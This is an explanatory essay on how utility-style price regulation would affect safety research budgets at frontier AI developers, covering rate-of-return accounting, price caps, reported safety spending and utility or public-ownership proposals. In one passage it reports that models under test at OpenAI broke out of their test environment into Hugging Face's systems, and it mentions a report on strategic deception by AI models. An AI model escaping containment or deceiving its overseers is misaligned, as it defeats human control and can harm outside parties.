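# Would utility-style regulation protect or erode safety research budgets at frontier AI developers?

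## How utility regulation sets prices and where research costs sit

Under utility regulation, firms that sell essential services such as electricity, gas, water or telephone lines stay privately owned and keep their profits, but a government commission controls what they may charge. Some lawyers, politicians and commentators want to extend this kind of regulation to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies also fund safety research to find and prevent dangerous behaviour in their models. This includes alignment research, which tries to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend. Customers do not buy this research directly, so developers pay for it out of general funds. If a regulator set an AI developer's prices, what would happen to research that brings in no direct revenue?

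No regulator has set prices for a frontier AI developer, so any answer has to draw on older industries and how their regulators calculate prices. Depending on how a regulator classifies it, the same $50 million of research can cost shareholders nothing, earn them a small return, or come out of their profit.

### The revenue requirement

Under cost-of-service regulation, also called rate-of-return regulation, the regulator works out the total income a firm needs from its customers in a year and sets prices to bring in that sum. The total is the revenue requirement. The Michigan State University Institute of Public Utilities' *Handout on Revenue Requirements and RB/ROR* (2017) gives the standard formula, which in words is:

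revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (permitted return × rate base)

Operating costs cover what the firm uses up within about a year, such as labor, fuel and supplies. Depreciation is a yearly charge that pays investors back for long-lived assets as they wear out or go out of date. The rate base is the value of the assets that serve customers, and US regulators usually value them at their original cost less the depreciation already charged. The permitted return is a percentage of the rate base that covers interest on the firm's debt and a profit for its shareholders. The handout's sample company has a rate base of 300 and a permitted return of 9%, so its return is 27. Adding operating costs of 37, depreciation of 8 and taxes of 14 gives a revenue requirement of 86. Dividing this by expected sales gives the average price.

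American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* explains that a utility generally passes operating costs to customers without a markup and earns its return on invested capital. That return is not guaranteed, since a firm whose costs turn out higher than the regulator assumed will earn less.

The formula also assumes that customers cannot easily leave. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes the underlying bargain, in which a state grants a utility a monopoly territory and the utility accepts price control and a duty to serve everyone there. Jamison writes in *Rate of Return* that the method has the advantage of letting prices follow a company's changing costs, but only where there is no competition. Frontier AI developers compete with one another and have no exclusive territories, which seriously limits the analogy. A regulator could approve a price that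 included safety research, and the developer might still fail to collect it because a rival outside the rules charged less.

### One research programme under different treatments

In *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) give the example of a utility with a $10 billion rate base and a permitted return of 8%, which may collect $800 million a year for its investors. Utilities typically raise about half their capital as debt and half from shareholders. Suppose this utility does the same, pays 6% on its debt and is permitted a 10% return to shareholders. Lenders then receive $300 million and shareholders $500 million. Suppose the utility now adds a research programme costing $50 million a year, and that income tax can be ignored.

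If the regulator approves the research as an operating cost, the company expenses it. The revenue requirement rises by $50 million, which customers pay, and shareholders still receive $500 million, the same as if the company did no research. Expensed research therefore neither raises nor lowers shareholders' earnings when the regulator sets prices.

Alternatively, the company may capitalise the research, which means recording the $50 million as an asset and recovering it over several years. With a five-year write-off, customers pay $10 million of depreciation in the first year plus an 8% return on the $50 million, or $14 million in all. The outstanding balance falls by $10 million a year, so the return shrinks too, and customers pay $62 million over the five years. From the fifth year, a company that capitalised $50 million every year would have $150 million of research in its rate base and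 collect $62 million a year.

Most of that extra $12 million compensates investors for waiting. If the company could raise capital at 7% while the regulator permitted 8%, its true surplus would be 1% of $150 million, or $1.5 million a year. This kind of gap causes the Averch-Johnson effect, which the Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Averch-Johnson Effect (AJ Effect)* defines as a tendency to over-invest when the permitted return exceeds the required return on capital.

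The regulator may also refuse to let the company recover the cost from customers, which is called a disallowance. The company can still do the research, but it has to pay for it out of the shareholders' $500 million, which lowers their return from 10% to 9%.

| Treatment of the $50 million | Added to customers' bills, first year | Shareholders' profit, first year |
|---|---|---|
| No research | $0 | $500 million |
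| Expensed and approved | $50 million | $500 million |
| Capitalised over five years | $14 million | $502.5 million, on $25 million more of their capital |
| Disallowed, but the company spends it anyway | $0 | $450 million |

As a compromise not shown in the table, regulators sometimes let the company recover the $50 million in five yearly instalments but keep it out of the rate base, so the company earns no return on the unrecovered balance. At an 8% cost of capital, those instalments are worth about $40 million on the day the company spends the money, so investors lose about $10 million.

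Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform System of Accounts Prescribed for Public Utilities and Licensees* (2020), a large US electric utility charges minor, general or recurring research to operating expenses. It may spread a large one-off cost over up to five years if the amount would otherwise distort the yearly figures. Research spending that belongs to a construction project goes into a construction account. The rules define research fairly generously, as work that relates reasonably to the utility's existing or future business, "broadly defined", or to the environment in which it operates. They exclude advertising, consumer surveys and studies of management.

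If a regulator applied these rules to AI, a safety team's salaries would probably count as operating costs, while computers the developer owned could enter the rate base. Safety and product teams may well share the same machines, so someone would have to decide how much of the hardware to assign to each.

### Rate cases, prudence and lag

Regulators review a company's costs and reset its prices in a rate case. The company files its proposed costs, consumer advocates and others may contest them, and the commission decides which to allow. It usually bases prices on a test year, a twelve-month period whose costs represent those of the years when the new prices will apply. NASUCA's *Revenue Requirement 101* (2022), a slide deck from the US association of state utility consumer advocates, describes test years based on past results, past results adjusted for known changes, and forecasts. The choice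 would matter for a fast-growing budget. If prices were based on past results alone, a developer that spent $50 million on safety research in the test year and doubled that amount annually would be spending $200 million two years later, while its prices still covered only $50 million.

Regulators also ask whether each cost was prudent, meaning reasonable for a company trying to keep its costs down. Jamison distinguishes two versions of this test for investments. In the first, regulators judge the decision by what managers knew when they made it. In the second, they also consider whether managers responded properly as conditions changed, which exposes the company to more second-guessing. Some jurisdictions also require an asset to be "used and useful", so that customers do not pay for equipment that contributes nothing to their service. For operating costs, regulators ask, among other things,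 whether the expense was a legitimate part of providing the service and typical of a normal year. They may refuse an exceptional cost or spread it over several years. They could treat a burst of testing before the release of an unusually capable model as such a cost.

Where the law allows it, a company can reduce the risk of refusal by seeking approval in advance. *Limited Rate Changes*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a US natural gas company do this for research costs it wants to recover through its prices. The company must file a five-year plan at least 180 days before the plan begins. The plan must relate the research to the interests of ratepayers, the public and the industry, and give enough detail for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to assess the chance of success. The commission must be satisfied that the spending is "valid, justifiable, and reasonable". Approval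 covers only projects that start in the first year, and continued recovery depends on yearly review. This gives a company some security, but the procedure might suit exploratory safety research poorly because the costs and prospects of such research are hard to state in advance.

Approval to recover a cost does not oblige the company to spend the money. Prices stay fixed until the next rate case, and the delay between a change in costs and the next reset is called regulatory lag. Suppose the regulator sets prices for three years that include $50 million a year of expensed research. A company that cuts the programme to $30 million a year keeps $20 million a year, or $60 million over the period. One that raises it to $80 million a year loses $90 million over the period. If the company has cut spending, the regulator may lower the allowance to match at the next rate case, and customers get the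 saving from then on.

Forecast test years create a related problem. Jamison warns that a company may project new plant, fail to build it, and collect a return on assets that do not exist. A company could likewise collect money for forecast research and not spend it. Regulators can respond with a ring-fenced allowance, which the company may spend only on a stated purpose, or a one-way balancing account, which returns unspent money to customers but does not reimburse overspending.

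The company also benefits from having some control over when its rates are reviewed. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis point out that a utility has a clear incentive to open a rate case when its cost of equity rises and little incentive when that cost falls. For the same reason, a company that had quietly cut its research budget would want to delay the next review.

### The floor under returns

The Constitution limits how low US regulators can set prices, because it forbids government to take private property without just compensation, and courts treat confiscatory prices as a taking. The classic statement of what a utility may earn comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bluefield Water Works & Improvement Company v. Public Service Commission* (1923). A West Virginia commission had valued a water company's property at $460,000 and allowed it a 6% return, or $27,600 a year. The Court rejected the valuation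 and held that 6% was too low. It said that a utility may earn what investors generally earn in other businesses with corresponding risks, and that the return should let the utility maintain its credit and raise the money it needs. However, a utility has no constitutional right to the profits of highly profitable or speculative ventures.

In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court still took investors' interests into account but gave regulators much more freedom to choose how they set rates. The commission had ordered Hope to cut its yearly revenue by at least $3.6 million. It allowed a 6.5% return on a rate base of $33.7 million, about $2.2 million a year, when Hope was earning at least $5.8 million. Hope wanted at least 8% on a rate base of $66 million. The justices upheld the order because its overall result was reasonable, leaving the company able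 to operate successfully, attract capital and compensate its investors for their risks.

Investors in a frontier AI developer could use these cases to argue for a high permitted return because their risks are high, but they could not insist on the very large profits they may have hoped for. The floor applies to the company's overall return, so it does not directly protect a safety research budget or any other single item.

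*Hope* also shows how a regulator can treat spending that predates regulation. The company had charged $12.6 million of early well-drilling to operating expenses and later wanted it in the rate base. The commission refused, reasoning that customers would pay twice. The justices upheld the prices without deciding that point. An AI developer that had expensed years of research before regulation began could expect the same objection, although the argument would be weaker if investors rather than customers had covered those costs.

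A regulated utility may be unable to recover even prudent spending through its prices, as happened in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989). Duquesne and another Pennsylvania utility had joined a venture to build nuclear plants, and the partners cancelled four of them in 1980, after Duquesne had spent about $35 million on the four. The state commission found the decisions reasonable at every stage and, in January 1983, let Duquesne recover the money over ten years. A state law approved a few weeks earlier kept a plant's cost out of the rate base and out of prices until the plant was used and useful. The commission read the law as keeping the cancelled plants out of the rate base only, but Pennsylvania's highest court held that it also barred the ten-year recovery. The U.S. Supreme Court found no unconstitutional taking, partly because nobody had shown that the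 companies' overall return was now unreasonable.

The Pennsylvania law made an exception for investments that produced no revenue and reduced no expense, if they were necessary to improve safety or environmental conditions at existing facilities. Legislators had evidently noticed that a strict usefulness test could penalise such spending. But the exception was narrow. It covered only existing facilities, and it allowed companies to recover the cost of these investments without requiring them to invest.

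### Price caps

Cost-of-service regulation ties prices to a firm's own costs, and a firm that saves money must eventually pass the saving on to customers. A price cap loosens that tie because the regulator sets a limit on prices for several years, and the firm keeps some or all of what it saves in that time.

The best-known price cap is the British formula RPI − X, which Littlechild (1983) proposed in *Regulation of British Telecommunications' Profitability* for the telephone company now known as BT. RPI is the rise in the retail price index, a measure of general inflation, and X is a percentage-point reduction fixed in advance. With inflation at 5% and X at 3, average prices may rise by up to 2%. The firm's own costs can change without changing the cap.

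The World Bank's *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?* explains that the proposal for BT covered a weighted basket of line rentals and local calls, the services in which Littlechild expected the company to keep some monopoly power. The paper also covers other industries. For British Gas, the formula became RPI − X + Y, where X was an expected productivity gain of 2% a year and Y passed the cost of buying gas to customers, because the company could not control that cost.

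Under a five-year cap, a company that abolishes the $50 million research programme at the start keeps $50 million a year, or $250 million before the next reset. If it waits until the final year, it keeps $50 million. It would gain the same amount by eliminating $50 million of waste, because the reward for efficiency does not depend on whether the lost activity was useful. Research that soon lowers operating costs can still pay for itself, but the cap does not reward research that prevents harm to outsiders or pays off after the reset. Placing safety research in a pass-through term like Y would remove the gain from cutting it, although the original reason for Y would not apply, because a developer controls its research budget.

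Price caps differ from cost-of-service regulation partly in degree. A utility that goes three years between rate cases also keeps its savings for up to three years. But under a cap, the firm cannot ask for higher prices whenever its costs rise, and everyone knows in advance how long the cap should last.

Choosing X requires a forecast, which critics questioned from the start. The MP Tim Eggar objected in the British Parliament that the formula assumed both that BT was already at an appropriate level of efficiency and that equipment costs would not fall significantly (Hansard, 1983). This objection would apply strongly to AI, where a regulator would have to guess how fast the cost of running a model will fall. If X were too low, the company would make large profits and the regulator would face pressure to intervene. Littlechild (2024), a former electricity regulator for Britain, recalls in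 *Incentive Regulation from the Inside* that the media thought he should have tightened the government's first five-year caps before they expired. A company that expects early intervention has less reason to seek savings, including by cutting research.

### Two meanings of cross-subsidy

Critics of a regulated firm's research spending sometimes call it a cross-subsidy, meaning that the firm funds one activity with income from another. The term covers two different situations.

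In the first, one group of customers pays for another. Economists commonly use two tests to detect this. Under the incremental-cost test, each group must pay at least the extra cost of serving it. Under the stand-alone-cost test, no group may pay more than it would cost to serve that group by itself. Suppose a network costs $100 million a year, and would cost $70 million if it served only households and $60 million if it served only factories. Factories should pay at least $30 million, the extra cost of adding them to a household network, and at most $60 million. By the same reasoning, households should pay between $40 million and $70 million. If households pay $75 million and factories $25 million, the arrangement fails both tests. When total income equals total cost, as it does here, an arrangement that fails one test also fails the other.

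Utility law usually treats this as an abuse because the paying customers have no other supplier. The firm may also use their money against its competitors. According to Jamison, one disadvantage of rate-of-return regulation is that it gives companies a way to shift costs from competitive markets to non-competitive ones. For instance, an AI developer with price-controlled subscriptions and an uncontrolled drug-discovery business could book shared costs to the subscriptions and undercut other drug-discovery firms.

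In the second situation, a firm's general income pays for work that earns nothing, such as safety research at AI developers and much basic research in other industries. Utility law has no comparable objection to this in principle. But price control changes who decides whether to fund such work, because a firm whose returns are held close to its cost of capital has little spare income for it. Customers pay for the research if the regulator accepts it as a legitimate cost, and shareholders pay for it otherwise.

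The two meanings overlap when the people who benefit are not the people who pay. Safety research on a future model might protect the public at large while today's subscribers pay for it, and a consumer advocate could call that one group subsidising another. *Hope* offers some support for this complaint. West Virginia had argued that the price of gas should reflect indirect benefits to the state where companies produced it, including conservation and tax revenue. The U.S. Supreme Court found that nothing in the Natural Gas Act justified high consumer prices on those grounds. But the Court was interpreting one statute, and the later federal rule on gas research expressly lets companies cite the public's interests. A legislature that wanted AI customers to pay for research that mainly protects other people would do well to say so in the law.

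## What frontier AI developers spend on safety research and who pays for it

Whether regulation would protect or erode safety research depends partly on what developers spend on it now, but there appears to be no audited figure for any of them. The limited public evidence consists of one company's estimate for a single week, rough counts of staff and publications, and grades from an outside panel.

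### What the public figures cover

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed much about its finances when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". That duty does not require the company to spend a set amount on safety research, and the total operating expenses it reports combine safety research with all other operating costs.

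The most direct figure is Anthropic's own estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such numbers. The 6% is a share of research computing only, and developers also use a lot of computing power to serve customers. If research took half of a developer's total, 6% of research computing would be 3% of the total. The figure leaves out salaries.

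Staff numbers are no more precise. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people work on safety there (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He described teams that build guardrails, run evaluations, train models to follow human values, write the specification for model behavior, and carry out investigations. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, or a few hundred people. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone employs more than 5,000 people in total.

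*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) looked instead at what companies publish. Finke had a language model judge from titles alone whether 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers concerned safety, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

Finke acknowledges that this method gives a short post the same weight as a major paper, and that it compares blog posts at two companies with a full index of papers at the third. One commenter on a cross-posted version of the article pointed out that the count missed many safety posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment site. Another objected that developers publish very little of their research on making frontier models more capable, so the published share is a poor measure of how they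 divide their effort. The fall at Anthropic may therefore reflect where and what the company publishes more than what it spends.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 2026. Anthropic received a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. No company scored above D+ in existential safety, the category that includes the indicators for technical safety research and support for outside researchers. The panel judged the quality of companies' practices, so its grades don't measure how much they spend.

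### Where safety research ends and product work begins

All of these numbers depend on the definition of safety research, because much alignment work also makes products better. For example, alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. This method later helped turn language models into chatbots that people wanted to use. A developer could honestly report this work as either safety research or product development.

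Suppose a developer spends $20 million on studying whether its models might deceive their operators, $80 million on making models follow instructions more reliably, and $100 million on detecting misuse by customers. Its safety research budget is $20 million if only work without an obvious commercial use counts, $100 million if all alignment research counts, and $200 million if misuse detection counts as well. Some critics would count none of it. One reader of Finke's article argued that no developer does any safety work that could prevent human extinction.

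Regulation would give developers reasons to prefer one definition of safety research over another. If customers had to pay for approved safety research, or if the regulator set a minimum for safety spending, a developer would gain by classifying as much work as possible as safety research. If the regulator instead refused to let developers charge customers for research that did not benefit them, a developer would want to describe its alignment work as product improvement.

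*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests how outsiders might check such labels. Each company would log its computing jobs, with details such as the user, the model and the type of chip, and then sort them into capabilities research and other uses. The method is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, and the paper argues that the basic version would fail if companies tried to cheat. Dean and Larsen think further checks could keep the error at around 6%. That may be good enough for capabilities research, which takes 66% of computing power in one of their examples. But if the error means six percentage points of all computing power, it would be at least as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reported.

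The form of safety spending is also changing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research. If models take over people's work, the money moves from salaries to computing. Under utility accounting, this could shift part of a safety budget from operating costs into the rate base, provided the developer owned the machines.

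### Customers, investors and who bears the cost

Developers do not sell safety research separately, so comparing their total revenue with their total costs is the best available guide to who pays for it. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, operating expenses of $17.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that these interim accounts are unaudited. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

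OpenAI depends far more on investors. Its audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the accounts, and the *Financial Times* verified them.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% |
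| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion | 96% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |

If developers funded safety research in the same proportions as their other spending, customers paid for nearly all of it at Anthropic in 2026, while investors paid for more than half of it at OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's position may have changed since then. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion in cash, so on balance it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money.

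However, the people who supply the cash do not necessarily bear the cost. Competition limits what a developer can charge. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. A developer in that position cannot easily raise prices to fund more safety research, so spending an extra $100 million would mostly reduce shareholders' profits, even if customers supplied all the cash.

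Safety research may also mean worse service for customers when computing power is scarce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides a fixed supply of computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking computing power from capabilities research for extra safety work delays better models, which customers would also have valued. If those models would improve service enough, customers lose less by giving up some computing power now. In Gan's baseline, using customers' share for extra safety work, concentrated early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. These numbers depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

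Investors also fund future spending. According to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic said its May 2026 funding round would support safety research, interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), more computing power and new products. Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million shares of its own at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading in November. At those prices, it would raise about $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees.

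A profit limit would threaten these two sources in different ways. The limit would affect a developer that relies on sales revenue as soon as the regulator reset its prices, and would leave it less spare profit to cover any safety research costs that the regulator disallowed.

A developer funded by investors may have no profit to limit yet, but the prospect of a limit could cut off its funding long before it earns any. Suppose investors put $10 billion into a developer that they think has a one-in-five chance of success and will otherwise be worthless. Ignoring the wait, they need $50 billion back if it succeeds to break even. If a regulator let them recover only their $10 billion plus 10%, their average payout would be $2.2 billion, and they would not invest. A regulator could permit a much higher return to reflect the risk, although US courts have held that utilities have no right to the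 profits of speculative ventures.

Existing spending commitments make safety research more exposed to either kind of squeeze. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, but it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. If a company's income fell, it would find it hard to get out of contracts like these, but it could cut a research programme much faster.

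### OpenAI's computing pledge

Safety budgets may also be insecure without regulation. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power later increased tenfold, the pledge would cover only 2% of the new total.

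In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much it delivered. Rosie Campbell, a former member of another OpenAI team that worked on readiness for artificial general intelligence, testified in court that the company had disbanded that team too by 2024, according to *openais safety record goes on trial courtesy of its rivals*.

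OpenAI has since accepted large safety costs of another kind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that in August 2026 the company introduced a system that monitors its riskiest work and adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. It acted after models under test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and after an unreleased model produced unexpectedly strong results. This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 pledge and goes to monitoring, which is a safeguard rather than research. But the episode suggests that an incident can increase safety spending faster than a promise made years earlier.

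OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, so its investors bear the cost. Under cost-of-service regulation, investors would probably also have borne it until the next rate case, after which the company could have asked customers to pay.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment and introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against.

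A commitment to pause gives a company a financial reason to fund safety research, although it doesn't set aside money for it. Suppose a developer expects its next model to earn $2 billion a month and cannot release it until certain safeguards work. Research that shortens the delay by one month is then worth up to $2 billion to shareholders. If the developer can release the model anyway, it loses this reason to pay for the research.

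The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors did. This supports the case for a common rule, since each company fears losing ground to the others. But a limit on prices or profits would not require any of them to pause.

Anthropic's revised policy still includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, which Rijo says would trigger extra safety rules. The company told investors in November that it might "imminently" reach that threshold. Its ownership structure also gives managers some protection from shareholders who might want to cut research. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz is sceptical about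 how much this helps, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. These arrangements let managers keep paying for safety research if they want to, but do not require them to spend any particular amount.

### Commercial reasons to pay for safety

Developers can also gain commercially from safety work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted AI companies to compete on safety. Large business customers are the most likely to reward it, because a model that leaked or destroyed their data could do them serious damage. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year. About 250 of them brought in more than $10 million each, or at least $2.5 billion together, so losing even a few would be costly. These figures do not show how much customers value safety compared with capability.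 Customers will probably pay for reliability they can observe, but they have less reason to pay for research on how a future model might harm other people.

A reputation for safety can help or hurt a developer. Many of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so a good safety record probably helped the company recruit them. But its safety positions have also cost it business. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases.

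Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harms that victims can sue over. Families have already sued OpenAI and Google for wrongful death, alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. The incentive is weaker for the largest risks, because shareholders cannot lose more than their company is worth, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but its shareholders' expected loss is at most $10 billion. Liability would therefore justify only a tenth of the spending the risk warrants.

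These incentives have not produced similar results at every developer. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. A regulator that only reviewed the costs such a company submitted would have almost no safety research spending to approve or refuse.

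## Proposals to regulate AI developers as utilities

Many people who want to treat AI as a public utility do not ask for price control. Some want to stop cloud computing companies from favouring their own AI models, some want the government to own shares in AI developers, and others want to require developers to have a licence. These policies could still raise or lower the income that pays for safety research.

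### Regulating private developers

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) sets out one of the most detailed legal proposals. It divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models, and applications. A few companies dominate the lower layers, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google leading in cloud computing. Narechania and Sitaraman, both law professors, worry that a company with power in one layer will use it to favour its own business in the next.

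Their remedies come largely from utility law. They include structural separation, which bars one firm from operating in two linked markets, and equal-access duties, which require a firm to serve all customers on the same terms. They also suggest rules that make it easier to switch providers, and a publicly owned cloud service to compete with the private ones. They note that regulators have sometimes set utilities' prices directly, but for AI they request uniform, public prices, which could be high or low.

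*AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, October 2026) explains that utility law has covered businesses as varied as railways, banks, grain elevators and blacksmiths. Lawmakers never had a fixed test for what counted as a utility, but most of these businesses provided services that other activities depended on, in markets where competition worked poorly. The goals Sitaraman lists include reliable service, fair prices, wide access and the protection of democracy. The list does not include protecting outsiders from a dangerous product, which is the purpose of much AI safety research. Sitaraman also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who predicts that intelligence will become "a utility like electricity or water". This prediction is about how people will use AI and does not commit Altman to price control.

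*Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, a July 2025 essay in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, begins with safety and jobs. It cites OpenAI's finding that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and a report for the state of California on signs of strategic deception by AI models. It also compares the models to electrical infrastructure. But the safety argument and the infrastructure comparison support different policies. The dangers would justify safety rules even if dozens of developers competed, while price control is usually justified by a company's monopoly power.

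### Public ownership

Utility regulation leaves a company in private hands, whereas under public ownership the government holds some or all of the shares and its influence depends on its votes. The US telephone industry has operated under both. According to Fortune (2026), the federal government ran the telephone lines from June 1918 to July 1919, then returned them to private owners, who rebuilt a monopoly under regulation.

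Commentators sometimes use the word "utility" for either arrangement. In *Will AI become a public utility?* (June 2026), a Reuters commentary carried by The Sun Daily, the columnist Mike Dolan suggests that government shareholdings could turn AI firms into "quasi-utilities". His main precedent is the 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel that the US government acquired in 2025, which had since risen in value from $10 billion to $50 billion. He does not discuss price control or research budgets.

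Dolan was responding to a plan from Senator Bernie Sanders for the government to take a 50% stake in each of the largest AI companies. People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, stresses that companies would hand over the shares to pay a one-time tax, so the government would not buy them. The government would also get equal representation on each company's board, and Sanders says it could use this power to block harmful decisions.

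Companies would pay the tax in shares, so it would take no cash from their research budgets. But existing investors would lose half their claim on future profits, and new investors might demand better terms if they feared a second tax. The government could use its shareholder votes to increase safety research, but it would also have a financial interest in higher profits.

Abdul El-Sayed, then seeking the Democratic nomination for a US Senate seat in Michigan, told reporters that Sanders's public ownership plan was a good way forward but needed strong enforcement, through either utility regulation or seats on company boards, according to The Manchester Mirror. He worried that the public might own half the stock while nobody enforced the safety requirements. He suggested federal banking oversight as a model, but the article reports no proposal from him on prices or research spending. The economist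 Cecilia Rikap has also argued that ownership does not guarantee control, as Jacobin (2026) reports, but she wants international democratic institutions rather than an American regulator.

Governments could also build their own AI systems. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, treat this as a separate policy from utility-style regulation of private firms and support both. A public laboratory could do safety research with tax money, regardless of private developers' profits.

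### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

The economic case for utility regulation rests mainly on the claim that frontier AI is a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly. A developer spends heavily on training before it earns anything (they cite an estimate of more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4), and then each use of the model costs little. A developer can also adapt one model to many purposes, such as checking code and planning holidays, more cheaply than separate companies could train a model for each. New competitors also need scarce computing power, data and skilled staff.

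The savings per task from having one firm instead of two shrink as the market grows. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and each task it performs costs 1 cent. If one firm performs 100 billion tasks, its average cost is 2 cents per task. If two firms each train a model and split the market, the average is 3 cents. But if demand grows to 10 trillion tasks, the averages are 1.01 cents for one firm and 1.02 cents for two. Duplicated training would then add only 0.01 cents per task, and competition could easily save customers more than that.

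But training costs may also grow. If they rose to $100 billion in the larger market, the averages would return to 2 and 3 cents. Vipra and Korinek accept that the potential market is large enough that more than one firm may survive at the frontier, and they expect intense competition among less capable models.

Since 2023, the market has looked more like a small group of rivals than a monopoly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still compete, and Anthropic has cut prices. Narechania and Sitaraman would reply that a few dominant firms can also abuse their power. That risk supports some regulation, but price control is harder to justify while customers can choose between several developers.

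Models that anyone can download weaken the monopoly argument further. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 matched leading US models while spending far less. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that such models will be enough to restore competition. Some licences forbid uses that would challenge the model's owner, and companies that run downloadable models may still rent computing power from the large cloud firms. Those firms can also copy successful products, as Amazon did when it created its own database service based on the open-source database MongoDB.

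These are better arguments for regulating cloud companies than for controlling model prices. If customers can run a downloadable model that is almost as good, a developer cannot charge much more for its own, even if both depend on the same cloud provider.

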